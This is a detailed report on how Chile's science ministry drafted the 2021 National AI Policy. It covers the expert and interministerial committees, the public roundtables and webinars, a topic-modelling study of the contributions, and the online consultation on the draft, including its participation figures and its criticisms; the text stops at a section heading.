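# How Chile drafted its 2021 National AI Policy: the expert committee, the roundtables and the public consultation

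## Why did Chile decide to write an AI policy, and what did the expert committee do?

Chile's National Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*) is a ten-year government strategy for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, or MinCiencia, led the drafting between 2019 and 2021. President Sebastián Piñera's government approved the policy by decree in September 2021 and launched it on 28 October, with an action plan that assigned measures to public bodies. The policy has three parts, or axes: enabling factors (talent, infrastructure and data); development and adoption; and ethics, regulation and socioeconomic impacts.

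Twelve specialists advised the ministry, and ministries and public services contributed through a separate committee. Members of the public took part in roundtables and online seminars during 2020, then in a consultation on a draft published that December. Each group's influence on the text is hard to establish, and depends partly on what officials and experts had decided before the public took part.

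### The decision to write a policy

MinCiencia began operating only on 1 October 2019, according to the Chilean news service Mediabanco. In the preamble to the decree that approved the AI policy (*Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, Diario Oficial, 2021), the government described the research system it had handed to the ministry as fragmented, poorly connected to citizens and business, and without much influence on public policy.

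Work on AI started before the ministry opened. In the first half of 2019, its officials and colleagues from the Ministry of Economy and the General Secretariat of the Presidency compared the AI strategies that other countries had published. They also surveyed the Chilean state and found more than 30 AI initiatives in public services, some still in design and others already running. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the December 2020 draft, gives this history. Andrés Couve, the science minister, took the analysis to Piñera, who told the ministry to write a national policy and an action plan. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the report on the consultation, dates that instruction to August 2019, as does Chile's earlier reply to a questionnaire from the World Intellectual Property Organization, WIPO's *Cuestionario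 sobre las políticas de inteligencia artificial* (2020).

Chile was motivated largely by comparison with other countries. In the final policy, which Ministerio de Ciencia published under the same title as the draft, officials recalled seeing a chance to join the leading countries, most of them in the northern hemisphere. In the draft, they added that Chile should take part in research and development and not merely import the technology. They cited an Inter-American Development Bank estimate that AI could add one percentage point to Chile's growth rate by 2035, and a 2020 index of government readiness for AI that ranked Chile 47th in the world. The index helped justify the policy but came out too late to have prompted the work, which began in 2019. The formal order for an AI policy and an action plan also came late, in the government's general science policy of October 2020, more than a year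 after the work began.

### Ten experts, then twelve

In September 2019 Couve convened ten experts to help write the policy's base document. That same month the Senate's Commission on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation, under Senator Guido Girardi, brought Piñera much the same idea in its own report, Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), whose subtitle refers to the urgency of developing a strategy. About a hundred specialists had worked on it over seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from the Chilean research centre AC3E. The report reviews eight countries and then Chile, where it identifies too few specialists, no general teaching of AI in schools, and university courses concentrated in computing, electronics and statistics. It also covers the risks of lost jobs, automated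 decisions about people, biased data and weakened privacy.

The Senate's advisers met Piñera on 12 September. El Mercurio's *Científicos analizan el tsunami cultural que depara la inteligencia artificial* (2019) reports that the president joked he would put 800 million dollars into AI if his tax reform passed, and the scientists replied that they would hold him to it.

The ministry then added to its committee two academics who had led the Senate's work. The draft does not say which two, but they were probably José Rodríguez and Juan Velásquez. According to the article in El Mercurio, both were attending the ministry's committee as invitees, while Néstor Becerra, who was interviewed with them, was already a member. Rodríguez had coordinated the Senate's technical committee, and Velásquez, Becerra and Álvaro Soto had sat on it. A third of the ministry's eventual committee therefore came from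 the Senate's group.

The final policy gives a slightly different account, in which the minister convened 12 experts at the start and two academics joined later. That would make 14, but both the draft and the final policy list 12 members. The ministry also changed its description of the group from "interdisciplinary" in the draft to "interdisciplinary and diverse" in the final policy.

### How varied was the committee?

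The draft's list gives each member's highest degree and main post.

| Member | Degree | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Marcelo Arenas | PhD, computer science | Universidad Católica; director of a data research institute |
| Néstor Becerra | PhD (field not given) | Universidad de Chile |
| Raphael Bergoeing | PhD, economics | Universidad Diego Portales; president of the National Productivity Commission |
| Alberto Cerda | PhD, law | Universidad de Chile; Ford Foundation |
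| Aisén Etcheverry | Master's, law | Head of the national research agency |
| María Paz Hermosilla | Master's, public administration | Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez; director of its GobLab |
| César Hidalgo | PhD, physics | University of Toulouse |
| María Pérez | PhD, economics | Data science lead at Airbnb |
| Andrea Rodríguez | PhD, spatial information | Vice-rector for research, Universidad de Concepción |
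| José Rodríguez | PhD, electrical engineering | Universidad Andrés Bello |
| Álvaro Soto | PhD (field not given) | Universidad Católica |
| Juan Velásquez | PhD, information engineering | Universidad de Chile |

Eight of the twelve members were men and four were women. Half worked in computing or engineering, counting Becerra, listed in the Senate's report under a department of electrical engineering, and Soto, an AI researcher. The others were two economists, two lawyers, a physicist and a specialist in public administration. Ten held university posts. Etcheverry ran a state agency, and Pérez was the only member whose main job was in a private company. Pérez's name is missing from the opening credits of both the final policy and the action plan, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción*, but it appears in the fuller list inside the policy.

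The ministry wrote in the final policy that the experts came from academia, the productive sector and civil society. The list clearly included academics, and Pérez came from business. The closest link to civil society was Cerda's job at the Ford Foundation, an American grant-maker, but the ministry removed that job from his entry in the final version. Nobody on the list held a post in a trade union, consumer association or digital-rights group.

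Critics also objected to the expert committee's mix of disciplines. The digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales asked people who had followed the process to assess it, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*, a comparison of four countries by Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022). Two of the Chilean informants said they were "little satisfied" and one "somewhat satisfied". Their reasons included that the committee was not multidisciplinary, and what they saw as neglect of the roundtables' discussion of cultural and social questions.

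Taken literally, the complaint about the committee is wrong, because five members came from law, economics and public administration, which are separate disciplines from computer science. It is much stronger as a complaint about which disciplines were represented, since the list shows no sociologist, anthropologist, philosopher, psychologist or education researcher. The Senate's technical committee had included a philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig, and a neuroscientist, Pedro Maldonado, but the ministry appointed neither. The final policy lists sociology among the fields of the experts who contributed to it. If this means the committee, the members' listed degrees do not support it, but it may include other contributors.

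The complaint rests on only three informants. They are probably the three Chileans whom Hernández and colleagues thank for their help: Carolina Gainza, a professor in a school of creative literature; Danielle Zaror of an observatory for algorithmic transparency; and Patricio Velasco, who worked for Derechos Digitales itself. People from literary studies and digital rights were well placed to notice what the committee lacked, but they also had a stake in the matter. Gainza later became undersecretary at the same ministry. According to Mediabanco, she co-led a meeting there that reunited the policy's experts at the request of Etcheverry, who was by then the minister.

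### Who advised and who wrote

In *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*, an article written before the policy was finished, committee member Andrea Rodríguez describes how the work was divided. The experts supplied ideas and reviewed the proposal, while a group managed by the ministry coordinated the work and did the writing.

That group was the Future Team, a unit in the minister's office. The draft lists six writers, including José A. Guridi, who is also listed as coordinator. Guridi was an engineer and ministerial adviser. His profile at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *José Antonio Guridi*, describes him as leading the creation of the policy. The final version lists Carlos Ávila as coordinator alongside Guridi and adds Jacinta Girardi to the writers.

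Guridi later co-wrote *Supporting Participation Processes Using NLP in Constrained Resources Settings* (Guridi, Pertuze and Zamora, 2024), a study of whether text-analysis software could have sorted the public's contributions. According to the study, the ministry's analysts had backgrounds in engineering, law, psychology and the social sciences, and none was an expert in computer science. Some of the disciplines missing from the committee were therefore present among the staff, which slightly weakens the informants' complaint. The committee suggested organising the discussion around three themes, heard regular progress reports while the staff analysed the roundtables, and reviewed the final document before publication.

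Those three themes became the policy's axes and may be the committee's most lasting contribution, though the idea was not wholly its own. In the draft, the ministry attributed the structure to its analysis of foreign strategies, and Andrea Rodríguez likewise writes that the policy drew on features common to other countries' plans. Both accounts can be true if the experts had those foreign examples in front of them when they proposed the structure. Members of the public could contribute content to the axes but did not choose them. Chile's 2020 reply to WIPO already included all three, under slightly different names, when the ministry had only just opened its call for contributions and had yet to hold most of its regional meetings.

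It is less clear how closely the committee followed the text after that. One informant told Hernández and colleagues that the version shared in meetings with experts did not match the one the ministry put out for consultation. Drafts do change between a meeting and publication, but if this one person's recollection is right, the experts had not seen everything the public was later asked to judge.

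The third body, the interministerial committee, coordinated the state's input. It began with the ministries that had worked on the 2019 comparison and added others as the drafting advanced. The final policy lists twelve ministries, four agencies and the judiciary. The ministries of health and of women are not on the list, although the policy has a section on gender. However, MinCiencia kept a separate network of contacts in other ministries to review the text. One of the four agencies appears to be the research agency that Etcheverry ran. If so, that agency had a place on both committees.

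The decree in the Diario Oficial calls this body an interministerial "team". It also mentions a separate interministerial committee responsible for science policy in general. On 24 June 2021 that committee heard how the AI policy had been developed, agreed to propose to the president that the work go ahead, and took charge of overseeing its execution.

None of these bodies had secured the money. Andrea Rodríguez pointed out that richer countries had budgeted hundreds of millions of dollars for their strategies. Based on the Chilean state's record in funding research, she expected it to favour training and business innovation over AI science. She thought the policy's impact would depend on a commitment that outlasted one government.

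### The delay and the turn to open drafting

The government originally planned to launch the policy in April 2020, about eight months after Piñera's instruction. In October 2019, protests over a rise in Santiago's metro fares grew into the largest social unrest Chile had seen in decades, and in March 2020 the pandemic reached the country. OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025), a database entry on Chile, gives both events as reasons for postponing the launch to early 2021 and says the extra time made broad participation possible. The launch was then delayed again, to October 2021.

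Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre go further in a conference abstract, *Building resilient technology policy through public participation*, arguing that the government had conceived the policy as a top-down process run by experts. In their account, the two crises increased pressure from groups that wanted to be involved and lowered the barriers to working from the bottom up. The authorities responded by encouraging roundtables that citizens convened themselves and by organising others in the regions. These discussions would now provide material for the draft, and the expert committee became purely consultative. They also argue that this openness helped the policy survive a change of government.

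Guridi coordinated the drafting that he studies. His co-author Julio Pertuzé led the Economy Ministry's Economy of the Future unit in 2018 and was Undersecretary of Economy and Small Businesses from 2020 to 2022, according to the mining association SONAMI (2026). His resignation took effect on 11 March 2022 (Diario Oficial, 2022), so he held high office in a ministry that sat on the interministerial committee while MinCiencia was writing the policy. Guridi also worked in the Economy of the Future unit at some point. Guridi and colleagues disclose that they accompanied and took part in the process, but the abstract omits their posts. Both men later worked for the consultancy that prepared UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*. They know things about the drafting that no outsider could, but they also have an obvious interest in the process having gone well.

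The dates support part of their argument. Chile told WIPO that regional roundtables had taken place in La Araucanía and Los Ríos in November 2019, a month after the unrest began, and that the open call for contributions had started in February 2020. By the time of that reply, the ministry also planned meetings in the remaining regions and a consultation on the draft. The call went out before Chile had a confirmed case of COVID-19, so the pandemic cannot explain the decision to open the process, though it may well have prolonged it. The unrest could explain the decision, but the November meetings would fit just as well with a plan made before the protests. The OECD entry describes a delay that gave officials more time, which is a different mechanism from pressure that forced them to act.

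It is also unclear how much the committee's role was reduced. According to the draft, its task from the outset was to support the writing of a base document, which already sounds advisory, but the ministry wrote that description after the role had changed.

Guridi and colleagues report that groups of specialists complained about the involvement of "lay people", and that the government replied that participants should not be divided into experts and non-experts. Guridi and colleagues do not name the groups, so the complaints may have come from outside the committee. Andrea Rodríguez, writing as a committee member, mentions the roundtables and the consultation without any such objection.

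## How did people contribute before there was a draft, and who were they?

MinCiencia began the public stage by publishing a tentative index of the topics it expected the policy to cover and inviting any person or organisation to contribute views, experience or knowledge. Before the draft came out, people could hold their own roundtable and report back, join one the ministry organised in their region, or attend an online seminar.

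### Self-convened roundtables

The ministry set few requirements for a self-convened roundtable. A group could discuss the whole outline or only the parts that interested it. According to Guridi and colleagues, the organisers then submitted their opinions through Google Forms, with open text boxes for the different themes. In early 2021, after taking part in both public stages, the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales wrote *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, comments that instead describe a form in a text file. The ministry may have used both.

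In the final policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia counted 70 of these roundtables and more than 1,300 participants, an average of about 19 people each. The organisers wrote up the results, so the ministry mostly read each group's account of its own discussion, which might leave out anyone who had disagreed with the rest of the table.

Derechos Digitales complained that people had no chance to question the proposed structure, either at this stage or in the later consultation. In the same comments, it credited the ministry and the expert committee with being open to civil society throughout.

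### Regional roundtables

About 400 people took part in the roundtables that the ministry organised itself. They worked on Mural, a website where people can add notes to a shared board. The ministry gave these discussions more structure by having each table work on one of the policy's axes.

The ministry ran 15 regional workshops and divided each into several roundtables, according to the OECD database entry *Chilean Participation Process on AI*. This is why official documents mention 69 regional roundtables while other descriptions mention 15 regional meetings. Each workshop had an average of four or five tables, with about six people at each.

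In both the draft and the final policy, the ministry wrote that it had organised roundtables in every region of the country. According to the OECD entry, however, the workshops covered only fifteen of Chile's sixteen regions, leaving out the Metropolitan Region, which contains Santiago. The entry is probably the better source. It predates the draft, since it refers to the public consultation as a future event, and it already gives the figure of 400 participants that the ministry went on using. If the ministry had added a Santiago workshop later, that figure should have risen. People in Santiago could still convene their own roundtables, and most of the expert committee worked at universities there, so the omission probably did little to reduce the capital's influence.

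### Webinars

Alongside the roundtables, the ministry held 15 webinars on AI from the viewpoint of different disciplines and put the recordings online. The 28 speakers were split equally between women and men. The ministry wrote that the webinars and roundtables let Chileans "co-construct" ideas about AI while learning about it, without top-down teaching.

The webinars seem to have served much more to inform the public than to shape the policy. The OECD entry classes them as a public awareness activity, while it lists both kinds of roundtable as consultations. The Ministerio de Ciencia's list of sources of input for the final policy includes the experts, the interministerial team, the roundtables and the public consultation, but not the webinars.

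### How many people took part?

The published totals differ mainly because the Ministerio de Ciencia gave two figures for webinar attendance in the final policy: more than 5,300 in the summary and more than 6,600 a few pages later. Adding the 1,700 roundtable participants gives a total of about 7,000 or 8,300 people.

Other documents give one of these two totals. The Ministerio de Ciencia's report on the consultation gives more than 7,000. The preamble to the decree in the Diario Oficial gives more than 8,000, although the policy text that follows it puts webinar attendance at 5,300, too low to produce that total. Hernández and colleagues also give over 8,000, as did Radio Antillanca in its coverage of the launch, though its figure included the consultation as well.

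The higher webinar figure is probably the more recent. The OECD entry already listed more than 6,000 attendees before the draft came out, which suggests that the ministry did not update its figure of 5,300. The ministry also did not explain how it counted the total of 8,300, which may include some people more than once. Somebody who watched three webinars and joined a roundtable could appear four times.

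Whichever total is right, webinar attendance makes up between three quarters and four fifths of it. About 1,700 people discussed the policy with others and left a written contribution. Some official wording hides this. In the consultation report, the Ministerio de Ciencia attributed its 7,000 participants to the expert committee, the interministerial group and the roundtables, and did not mention webinars. In the decree, the government said more than 8,000 people had participated in the policy's "elaboration".

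Guridi and colleagues make a different mistake, writing that 6,500 citizens evaluated the draft. The ministry received 209 responses to its consultation. They probably confused consultation responses with webinar attendance, which was close to 6,500.

### Who were they?

The ministry published the participants' sectors for both sorts of roundtable.

| Sector | Regional (about 400 people) | Self-convened (over 1,300 people) |
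|---|---|---|
| Academia | 39% | 22% |
| Industry | 30% | 35% |
| Public sector | 17%, together with civil society | 7% |
| Civil society | Counted with the public sector | 36% |
| Other | 14% | None listed |

Applying these percentages to the headcounts gives rough shares for all 1,700 participants. Industry was the largest group, at about a third, and academia made up about a quarter. Civil society made up between 27% and 32%, depending on how the regional figure of 17% is divided. Civil society was therefore much better represented at the roundtables than on the expert committee, almost entirely because organisations and citizens had arranged their own roundtables.

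Hernández and colleagues noticed the same contrast and suggested that someone investigate it. One possible reason is that any group could hold a self-convened roundtable, whereas attendance in the regions depended on whom the ministry managed to reach. The contrast may also be less reliable than it looks. There were only 70 self-convened groups, so a few large ones could have changed the percentages substantially. The figures also come without definitions, so it is unclear whether a business association, for example, counted as industry or as civil society.

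Very little is known about the participants beyond their sector. Hernández and colleagues found a breakdown by gender only for the later consultation, and no information on the participation of historically marginalised groups or people living far from cities. The ministry held regional workshops outside the capital, but this doesn't establish whether anyone came from outside the regional capitals. Hernández and colleagues also found no measures to help people with disabilities, or people whose first language is not Spanish, to take part.

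The Chilean informants reported no technological, financial or geographic barriers to taking part. This is weak evidence because they had all followed the process, so they did not include people who could not get online or never heard about the roundtables.

### From the roundtables to a draft

The ministry had no budget for the process, so its staff used free online tools to collect and analyse the contributions. According to Guridi and colleagues, two interns coded the regional material by hand, labelling comments to group similar ones together. Senior officials then reviewed this work and looked for emerging topics and tensions between participants. Analysing both sets of roundtables took about four months.

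The material was awkward to work with. The study's spreadsheets had 2,092 rows for the regional roundtables, where 400 people took part, and 597 for the self-convened ones, where 1,300 did. The regional participants probably produced more entries because they were adding short notes to a board. Some responses had fewer than ten words, and the contributions ranged from transcripts of what people had said to participants' own summaries.

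In the draft, the Ministerio de Ciencia wrote that it had analysed the contributions in depth, consolidated them with the discussions among ministries and experts, and used the result to structure the objectives and strategies. It did not say how it had weighed a comment from a roundtable against advice from an expert or a request from another ministry. Hernández and colleagues point out that it also did not publish the discussions. After the staff had merged everything, outsiders could not tell which ideas had come from the public.

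### Could software have done the sorting?

Guridi and colleagues later used the roundtable data to test whether a simple program could have found the topics that the ministry's staff had identified by hand. They were interested in saving labour, but their results also provide the best available comparison between what people discussed and what the ministry put in the draft.

They used latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, a common form of topic modelling. LDA ignores the order of words and looks for words that tend to occur in the same documents. If "teacher", "school" and "curriculum" keep turning up together, for instance, the algorithm will probably place them in one topic. It treats each topic as a list of words with different probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics:

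P(word in a document) = sum over all topics of P(word given the topic) × P(topic in the document)

The algorithm estimates the probabilities on the right-hand side from the texts. The researchers must choose the number of topics and then work out what each one is about.

The team removed common Spanish words that carry little meaning and merged the short responses by sub-theme, which left 146 documents from the self-convened roundtables and 273 from the regional ones. They ran LDA repeatedly on each set, with the number of topics ranging from 2 to 30, and scored each run for coherence, a measure of how closely a topic's main words are related in meaning. They then worked down from the highest-scoring run, rejecting any whose topics were too broad or overlapped. This gave them 10 topics for the self-convened roundtables and 27 for the regional ones.

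Two researchers then read each topic's keywords and its three most representative quotations, and agreed on a one-sentence summary. A third, who had policymaking experience, adapted these summaries to the language of AI policy. Finally, one researcher compared the topics with the draft's 26 objectives, a second checked the matches, and all three authors settled the disagreements.

The topics matched 20 of the draft's 26 objectives. The team searched the data by hand for the other six and found that participants had discussed three of them, although the algorithm had not formed matching topics, and had never discussed the other three. The study's headline result of 87% (20 out of 23) leaves out the three that were never discussed, because no program could have found them in the data. With all 26 objectives included, the figure is 77%.

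The regional topics matched 19 objectives and the self-convened topics matched 18, with 17 objectives matched by both. This overlap is reassuring because the two groups met separately and worked in different ways. However, one self-convened topic was so broad that it matched 11 objectives, and some of the 18 may have matched only that topic.

Three of the six unmatched objectives are numbered 3.6, which is the gender section in the draft. If the study kept the draft's numbering, participants never discussed one of these objectives, and they discussed the other two but the algorithm didn't match them. In that case, at least one part of the gender section must have come from somewhere other than the roundtables.

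Two of the 37 topics, one from each set of roundtables, had no corresponding objective. Almost every subject that came up often enough to form a topic therefore has some counterpart in the draft.

The researchers presented the method as a way to help officials, not replace them. They needed to read only 111 of the 419 merged documents (26.5%) to interpret the topics, but they also spent time comparing different sets of topics. They acknowledged that the topics were too general for a ministry to act on.

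### What a matching topic can show

The 87% is not the share of the draft that came from the public. The study did not measure that share, and there are several reasons why its matches cannot show it.

Some agreement between the comments and the policy's objectives would have appeared even if the staff had never read the comments, because participants and officials were working from the same outline. The ministry chose the headings, people commented under them, and the staff then wrote objectives under much the same headings. The researchers also merged the comments by sub-theme before running the algorithm, which made the topics more likely to follow the ministry's own divisions.

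Many of the ideas were also in circulation before the roundtables. In September 2019, before the first regional roundtable, the Senate's report had pointed to the lack of teaching about AI in schools. The draft has an objective on such teaching, and people at the roundtables may well have asked for one too. A match between the draft and participants' requests can't show that they caused an objective, because it doesn't show what the ministry planned to write before it heard from them.

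A topic also doesn't show what position anyone took. LDA works from which words occur together, so a comment in favour of facial recognition and one demanding a ban on it could easily end up in the same topic. An objective on facial recognition would match both comments but could satisfy only one. A ministry can therefore include a subject and still leave out most of what people said about it. This may be why the study seems to conflict with the informants of Hernández and colleagues, who felt that the ministry had ignored what the roundtables said about the social and cultural side of AI.

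A smaller problem is that the researchers who matched the topics to policy objectives already knew the draft, and two of the three had held government posts while the ministry was writing the policy. They put the topics into policy language before comparing them, which could have made the topics and objectives look more alike than they were. It would have been better if someone who had never seen the draft had done the matching.

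The study matched 23 of the 26 objectives to discussions at the roundtables. Up to 23 could therefore owe something to the roundtables, but it is unknown how many do. The three objectives that nobody discussed are more informative than the matches, because they show that the ministry added material of its own.

### What officials want from such tools

Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) later asked officials how they would use this kind of software. For *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, they interviewed seven politically appointed heads of institutions and 13 public servants from five Chilean ministries and a Uruguayan agency. Six of the 20 came from MinCiencia. Each interviewee chose which participation process to describe, so the interviews are not specifically about the AI policy. The team found its first interviewees through one author's contacts in the Chilean government.

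The politicians and public servants wanted different things. All seven politicians talked about gaining legitimacy, compared with three of the 13 public servants. All the public servants talked about reducing their workload, compared with one politician. Some said they had so little time that they asked narrower questions to receive less material, a drawback of the manual method that participant counts don't show.

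Politicians tended to trust the software more. Six public servants raised the risk of errors in the analysis, and no politician did. One politician described the software as "not interpreting, only processing data". The LDA study is evidence against that view, since the researchers had to choose the number of topics, reject the unconvincing ones and write a description of each.

Ten of the 13 public servants and three of the seven politicians discussed traceability as a condition for using such tools responsibly. Guridi and colleagues report that most interviewees wanted an easy way to trace a result back to the original comments.

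## How did the public consultation on the draft work, and what did it find?

MinCiencia put the draft on its website with an online form, open from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. The questions were much narrower than those at the roundtables. Anyone could respond, either personally or for an organisation, without registering, and the answers were anonymous.

The form consisted mostly of rating questions. In its report on the results, the Ministerio de Ciencia gives scores for 33 items: the policy's general objective, six guiding principles and 26 specific objectives. Respondents rated each on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or chose "don't know". They could skip sections that did not interest them and add comments, though Derechos Digitales, which filled in the form, reported a limit of 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words.

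The ministry may have extended the deadline. InvestChile's *Chile to have a National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021), a post by the government's foreign-investment agency, gives the closing date as 6 January. The post is dated 1 February, after the consultation had ended, but it draws on a newspaper article and probably repeats an earlier deadline. That deadline would have given people about three weeks to respond, including Christmas and New Year.

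### Who answered

The ministry received 209 responses. Hernández and colleagues count 180 from individuals and 29 from organisations.

| Characteristic | Share of the 209 responses |
|---|---|
| Men | 71.3% |
| Women | 21.1% |
| Aged 26 to 65 | 88.5% |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 58.9% |
| Lived in the Metropolitan Region | 50.7% |

Another 28.2% had a university degree as their highest qualification, so almost nine in ten respondents were graduates. Nobody from the regions of Antofagasta, O'Higgins or Maule responded. The published profile does not include respondents' occupations or sectors, so it is unclear how many worked in AI, or whether the 29 organisations were mainly companies, universities or campaign groups.

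According to InvestChile, the ministry wanted to hear from AI researchers and developers, and from citizens who encounter the technology in daily life. Judging by their education, respondents were probably much more like the researchers and developers.

The respondents chose to take part, so their answers can't show what share of Chileans supported the policy. People with a professional interest in AI or a strong objection to the draft had more reason to respond than people who had never heard of it. A margin of error would not help, because it measures only the chance variation in a random sample. The responses are more useful for finding problems in the draft, since even one unrepresentative respondent can help the ministry by spotting a legal error.

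The imbalance between men and women could also have affected the scores. For example, if 95% of women and 78% of men supported an objective on gender, overall support would be about 82% with this mix of respondents, but between 86% and 87% with equal numbers of men and women. The ministry could correct for this by weighting women's answers more heavily, but the 44 or so women who answered may have differed from the women who did not.

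### Conflicting figures

In their study of topic modelling, Guridi and colleagues mistakenly count 6,500 citizens as respondents and add more than 200 institutions to that total. They also date the draft's release to December 2021, which must be wrong because they write in the same paragraph that Piñera presented the final policy in October 2021.

The number of institutions also seems to be wrong. The decree in the Diario Oficial gives 209 "natural and legal persons", meaning individuals and organisations together, and Guridi and colleagues probably took that total for institutions alone. The number of participants matters because their paper also reports more than 80% support for the draft. That percentage is roughly right, but it is based on about 200 respondents, not 6,700.

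### What the respondents thought of the draft

On the general objective, 87.2% agreed or strongly agreed and 8% disagreed or strongly disagreed. The ministry's percentages fit about 187 answers to this question, so around 163 people probably supported the objective. For each item on the form, about 184 to 189 of the 209 respondents seem to have given a rating and the other 20 to 25 to have skipped it.

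Support was high throughout. It exceeded 80% on 31 of the 33 items, and the differences between items were fairly small.

| Item | Agreed or strongly agreed | Disagreed or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching about AI in schools | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| Raising research productivity to at least the OECD average | 90.2% | 3.3% |
| Governing AI in a way that respects fundamental rights | 89.9% | 4.8% |
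| General objective | 87.2% | 8.0% |
| Helping and protecting workers affected by automation (two objectives) | 85.0% and 80.7% | 9.6% and 8.5% |
| Gender equity in automation's effects on jobs and in AI systems (two objectives) | 82.3% and 81.3% | 7.0% and 9.1% |
| "Globalised AI" principle | 80.8% | 6.4% |

Only 16 to 18 people disagreed with each of the objectives on workers, and about six disagreed with the one on research. With numbers this small, a sample with more trade unionists and fewer people with postgraduate degrees might well have ranked the objectives differently.

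"Globalised AI", which concerned Chile's place in international work on AI, had the least support of the six principles. Only 44.4% of respondents strongly agreed with it, compared with 63.6% for the principle on sustainable economic development. Much of the weaker support was indifference, as 12.3% neither agreed nor disagreed.

The lowest score on the form, 75.4%, appears to be for the cybersecurity objective. About one in ten respondents chose "don't know" for that item, and only 6.4% disagreed, so the low score reflects uncertainty more than opposition.

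### Could the ratings capture disagreement?

Derechos Digitales objected to using agreement scales at all. A person may support an idea but reject the ministry's wording of it, and a single rating cannot record both opinions.

One of the draft's objectives was to protect workers facing automation and help them resolve disputes, while taking care not to harm productivity or the adoption of technology. An employer might disagree because the objective protected workers too much, and a trade unionist because it put a condition on that protection, but their answers would look identical in the results. The general objective was to "empower the country" in using and developing AI while encouraging debate about its consequences. Derechos Digitales complained that a country is an abstraction that hides conflicts between the people in it. Someone who shared this concern but liked the rest of the objective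 had no obvious rating to choose.

The group also argued that Likert scales push people towards the middle option, but that does not seem to have happened here. "Strongly agree" was the most popular answer to every item, and the share choosing the middle option ranged from 2.6% to 13.9%.

The form may also have pushed people towards agreement. One of the Chilean informants told Hernández and colleagues that the questions were highly suggestive and could produce approval of up to 75% on some topics. Approval was higher than that on every item, which may partly reflect real support. The complaint comes from one informant, but the wording of the draft supports it. Few people would reject "safe AI" or "inclusive AI" as a principle, and respondents did not have to rank the objectives or choose between them on a limited budget.

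The scores are still somewhat informative, since the share of respondents who strongly agreed ranged from 44.4% to 71.2% across items. The ministry could see which proposals were relatively unpopular, but it needed the written comments to find out why.

### Was there enough room to comment?

The 1,500-character limit was probably adequate for a comment on a single objective, but it was a much bigger obstacle to criticising the policy as a whole. Derechos Digitales, for example, wanted to move legal rules from the third axis to the enabling factors, arguing that the law determines which uses of AI are legitimate. It also wanted gender to guide the entire policy. Both proposals affected several sections and needed some explanation.

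This is also why the group complained that it had no opportunity to question the document's structure. Some respondents did so anyway, and the ministry later reordered the topics in one axis after they suggested it. But they had to raise the matter unprompted, on a form organised around the existing structure.

Chile had used a more open format before. Viollier's *Towards a New Regulatory Framework for Chile* describes the government's 2016 consultation on its first cybersecurity policy. That form began with a general question about the document and a question about errors, followed by a blank space for each main part, and it did not ask for ratings. Written answers take longer to read, which would have been difficult for a ministry with no budget for participation. But one open question about the whole draft would have met much of the objection, and the ministry could have kept the ratings.

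Derechos Digitales, encouraged by the ministry's openness to civil society, avoided the limit by sending its criticisms in a separate six-page document. The limit was therefore less of a barrier for an organisation with staff and contacts than for an individual, who might not have known they could do this.

### Who could use the form?

Hernández and colleagues assessed access separately and gave the ministry a mixed review. They approved of the open invitation, which the ministry publicised by email, on its website and on social media. They also thought that the information was adequate for preparing a response and that people had enough time to comment, which they counted as 42 days. If the deadline was originally 6 January, though, anyone who planned around it had only about half that time.

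Their main criticism was that people could take part only online. The objection is sound, because people without a usable internet connection had no other way to respond. The pandemic made meetings difficult, but it didn't rule out paper forms or comments by telephone. How much difference this made is less clear. Respondents were highly educated, as one would expect if the online form missed people with poor internet access, but a long document about AI might have attracted much the same group on paper.

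Hernández and colleagues also argue that the ministry could have translated the policy into indigenous languages, because AI systems may reinforce ethnic prejudice. Their informants replied that such translations are uncommon in Chile, but that is a weak justification for the omission. Translation might not have added many responses, since most speakers of these languages also speak Spanish. But it would have shown indigenous communities that the ministry wanted to hear from them, especially if it had also contacted them directly.

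The lack of provision for people with disabilities is harder to defend. Hernández and colleagues found no arrangements for blind people, for example, to read the draft. They note that Brazil's consultation platform already had a feature for people with visual disabilities, so such arrangements were clearly feasible. The ministry did not include ethnicity or disability in its profile of respondents, so their ethnic makeup and the number with disabilities are unknown.

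### Was 209 a good turnout?

Hernández and colleagues call the AI consultation's 209 contributions "a respectable number" and compare it with the 155 that the cybersecurity consultation received. However, the 209 are people and organisations that answered the AI form, while the 155 are comments, and Viollier reports that these came from only 43 participants.

The AI consultation had almost five times as many participants as the 2016 consultation. The whole increase came from individuals, whose number rose from four to 180. Some of that growth may be because rating a list of statements takes less effort than writing an answer. The number of organisations fell from 39 to 29, even though the AI consultation was open for more than twice as long. The number of comments cannot be compared because the ministry's report does not give a total.

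The turnout looks less impressive next to that of the ministry's consultation on its gender-equality policy for science and technology, which ran from 18 December 2020 to 24 January 2021. According to a list published by the Ministerio de Ciencia, 1,550 people took part in that consultation, more than seven times as many as in the one on AI. Both ran on the ministry's website at almost the same time, so neither the holidays nor the reliance on the internet can explain the gap. AI may have interested fewer people, or the draft may have looked too technical.

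Interest seems to have grown later. The online consultation on the AI policy's update received 600 responses, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). That is almost three times the earlier figure, but well below the turnout for the gender-equality policy.

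## What changed in the final policy, and can the changes be traced to participants?

In the about eight months between the end of the consultation and the decree that approved the policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia rewrote the general objective, cut the principles from six to four and increased the specific objectives from 26 to 28. It described many of the changes in a report on the consultation, published in October 2021 to give participants "effective feedback". The report is useful, but several of its explanations do not match the draft and final texts.

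### A new objective and fewer principles

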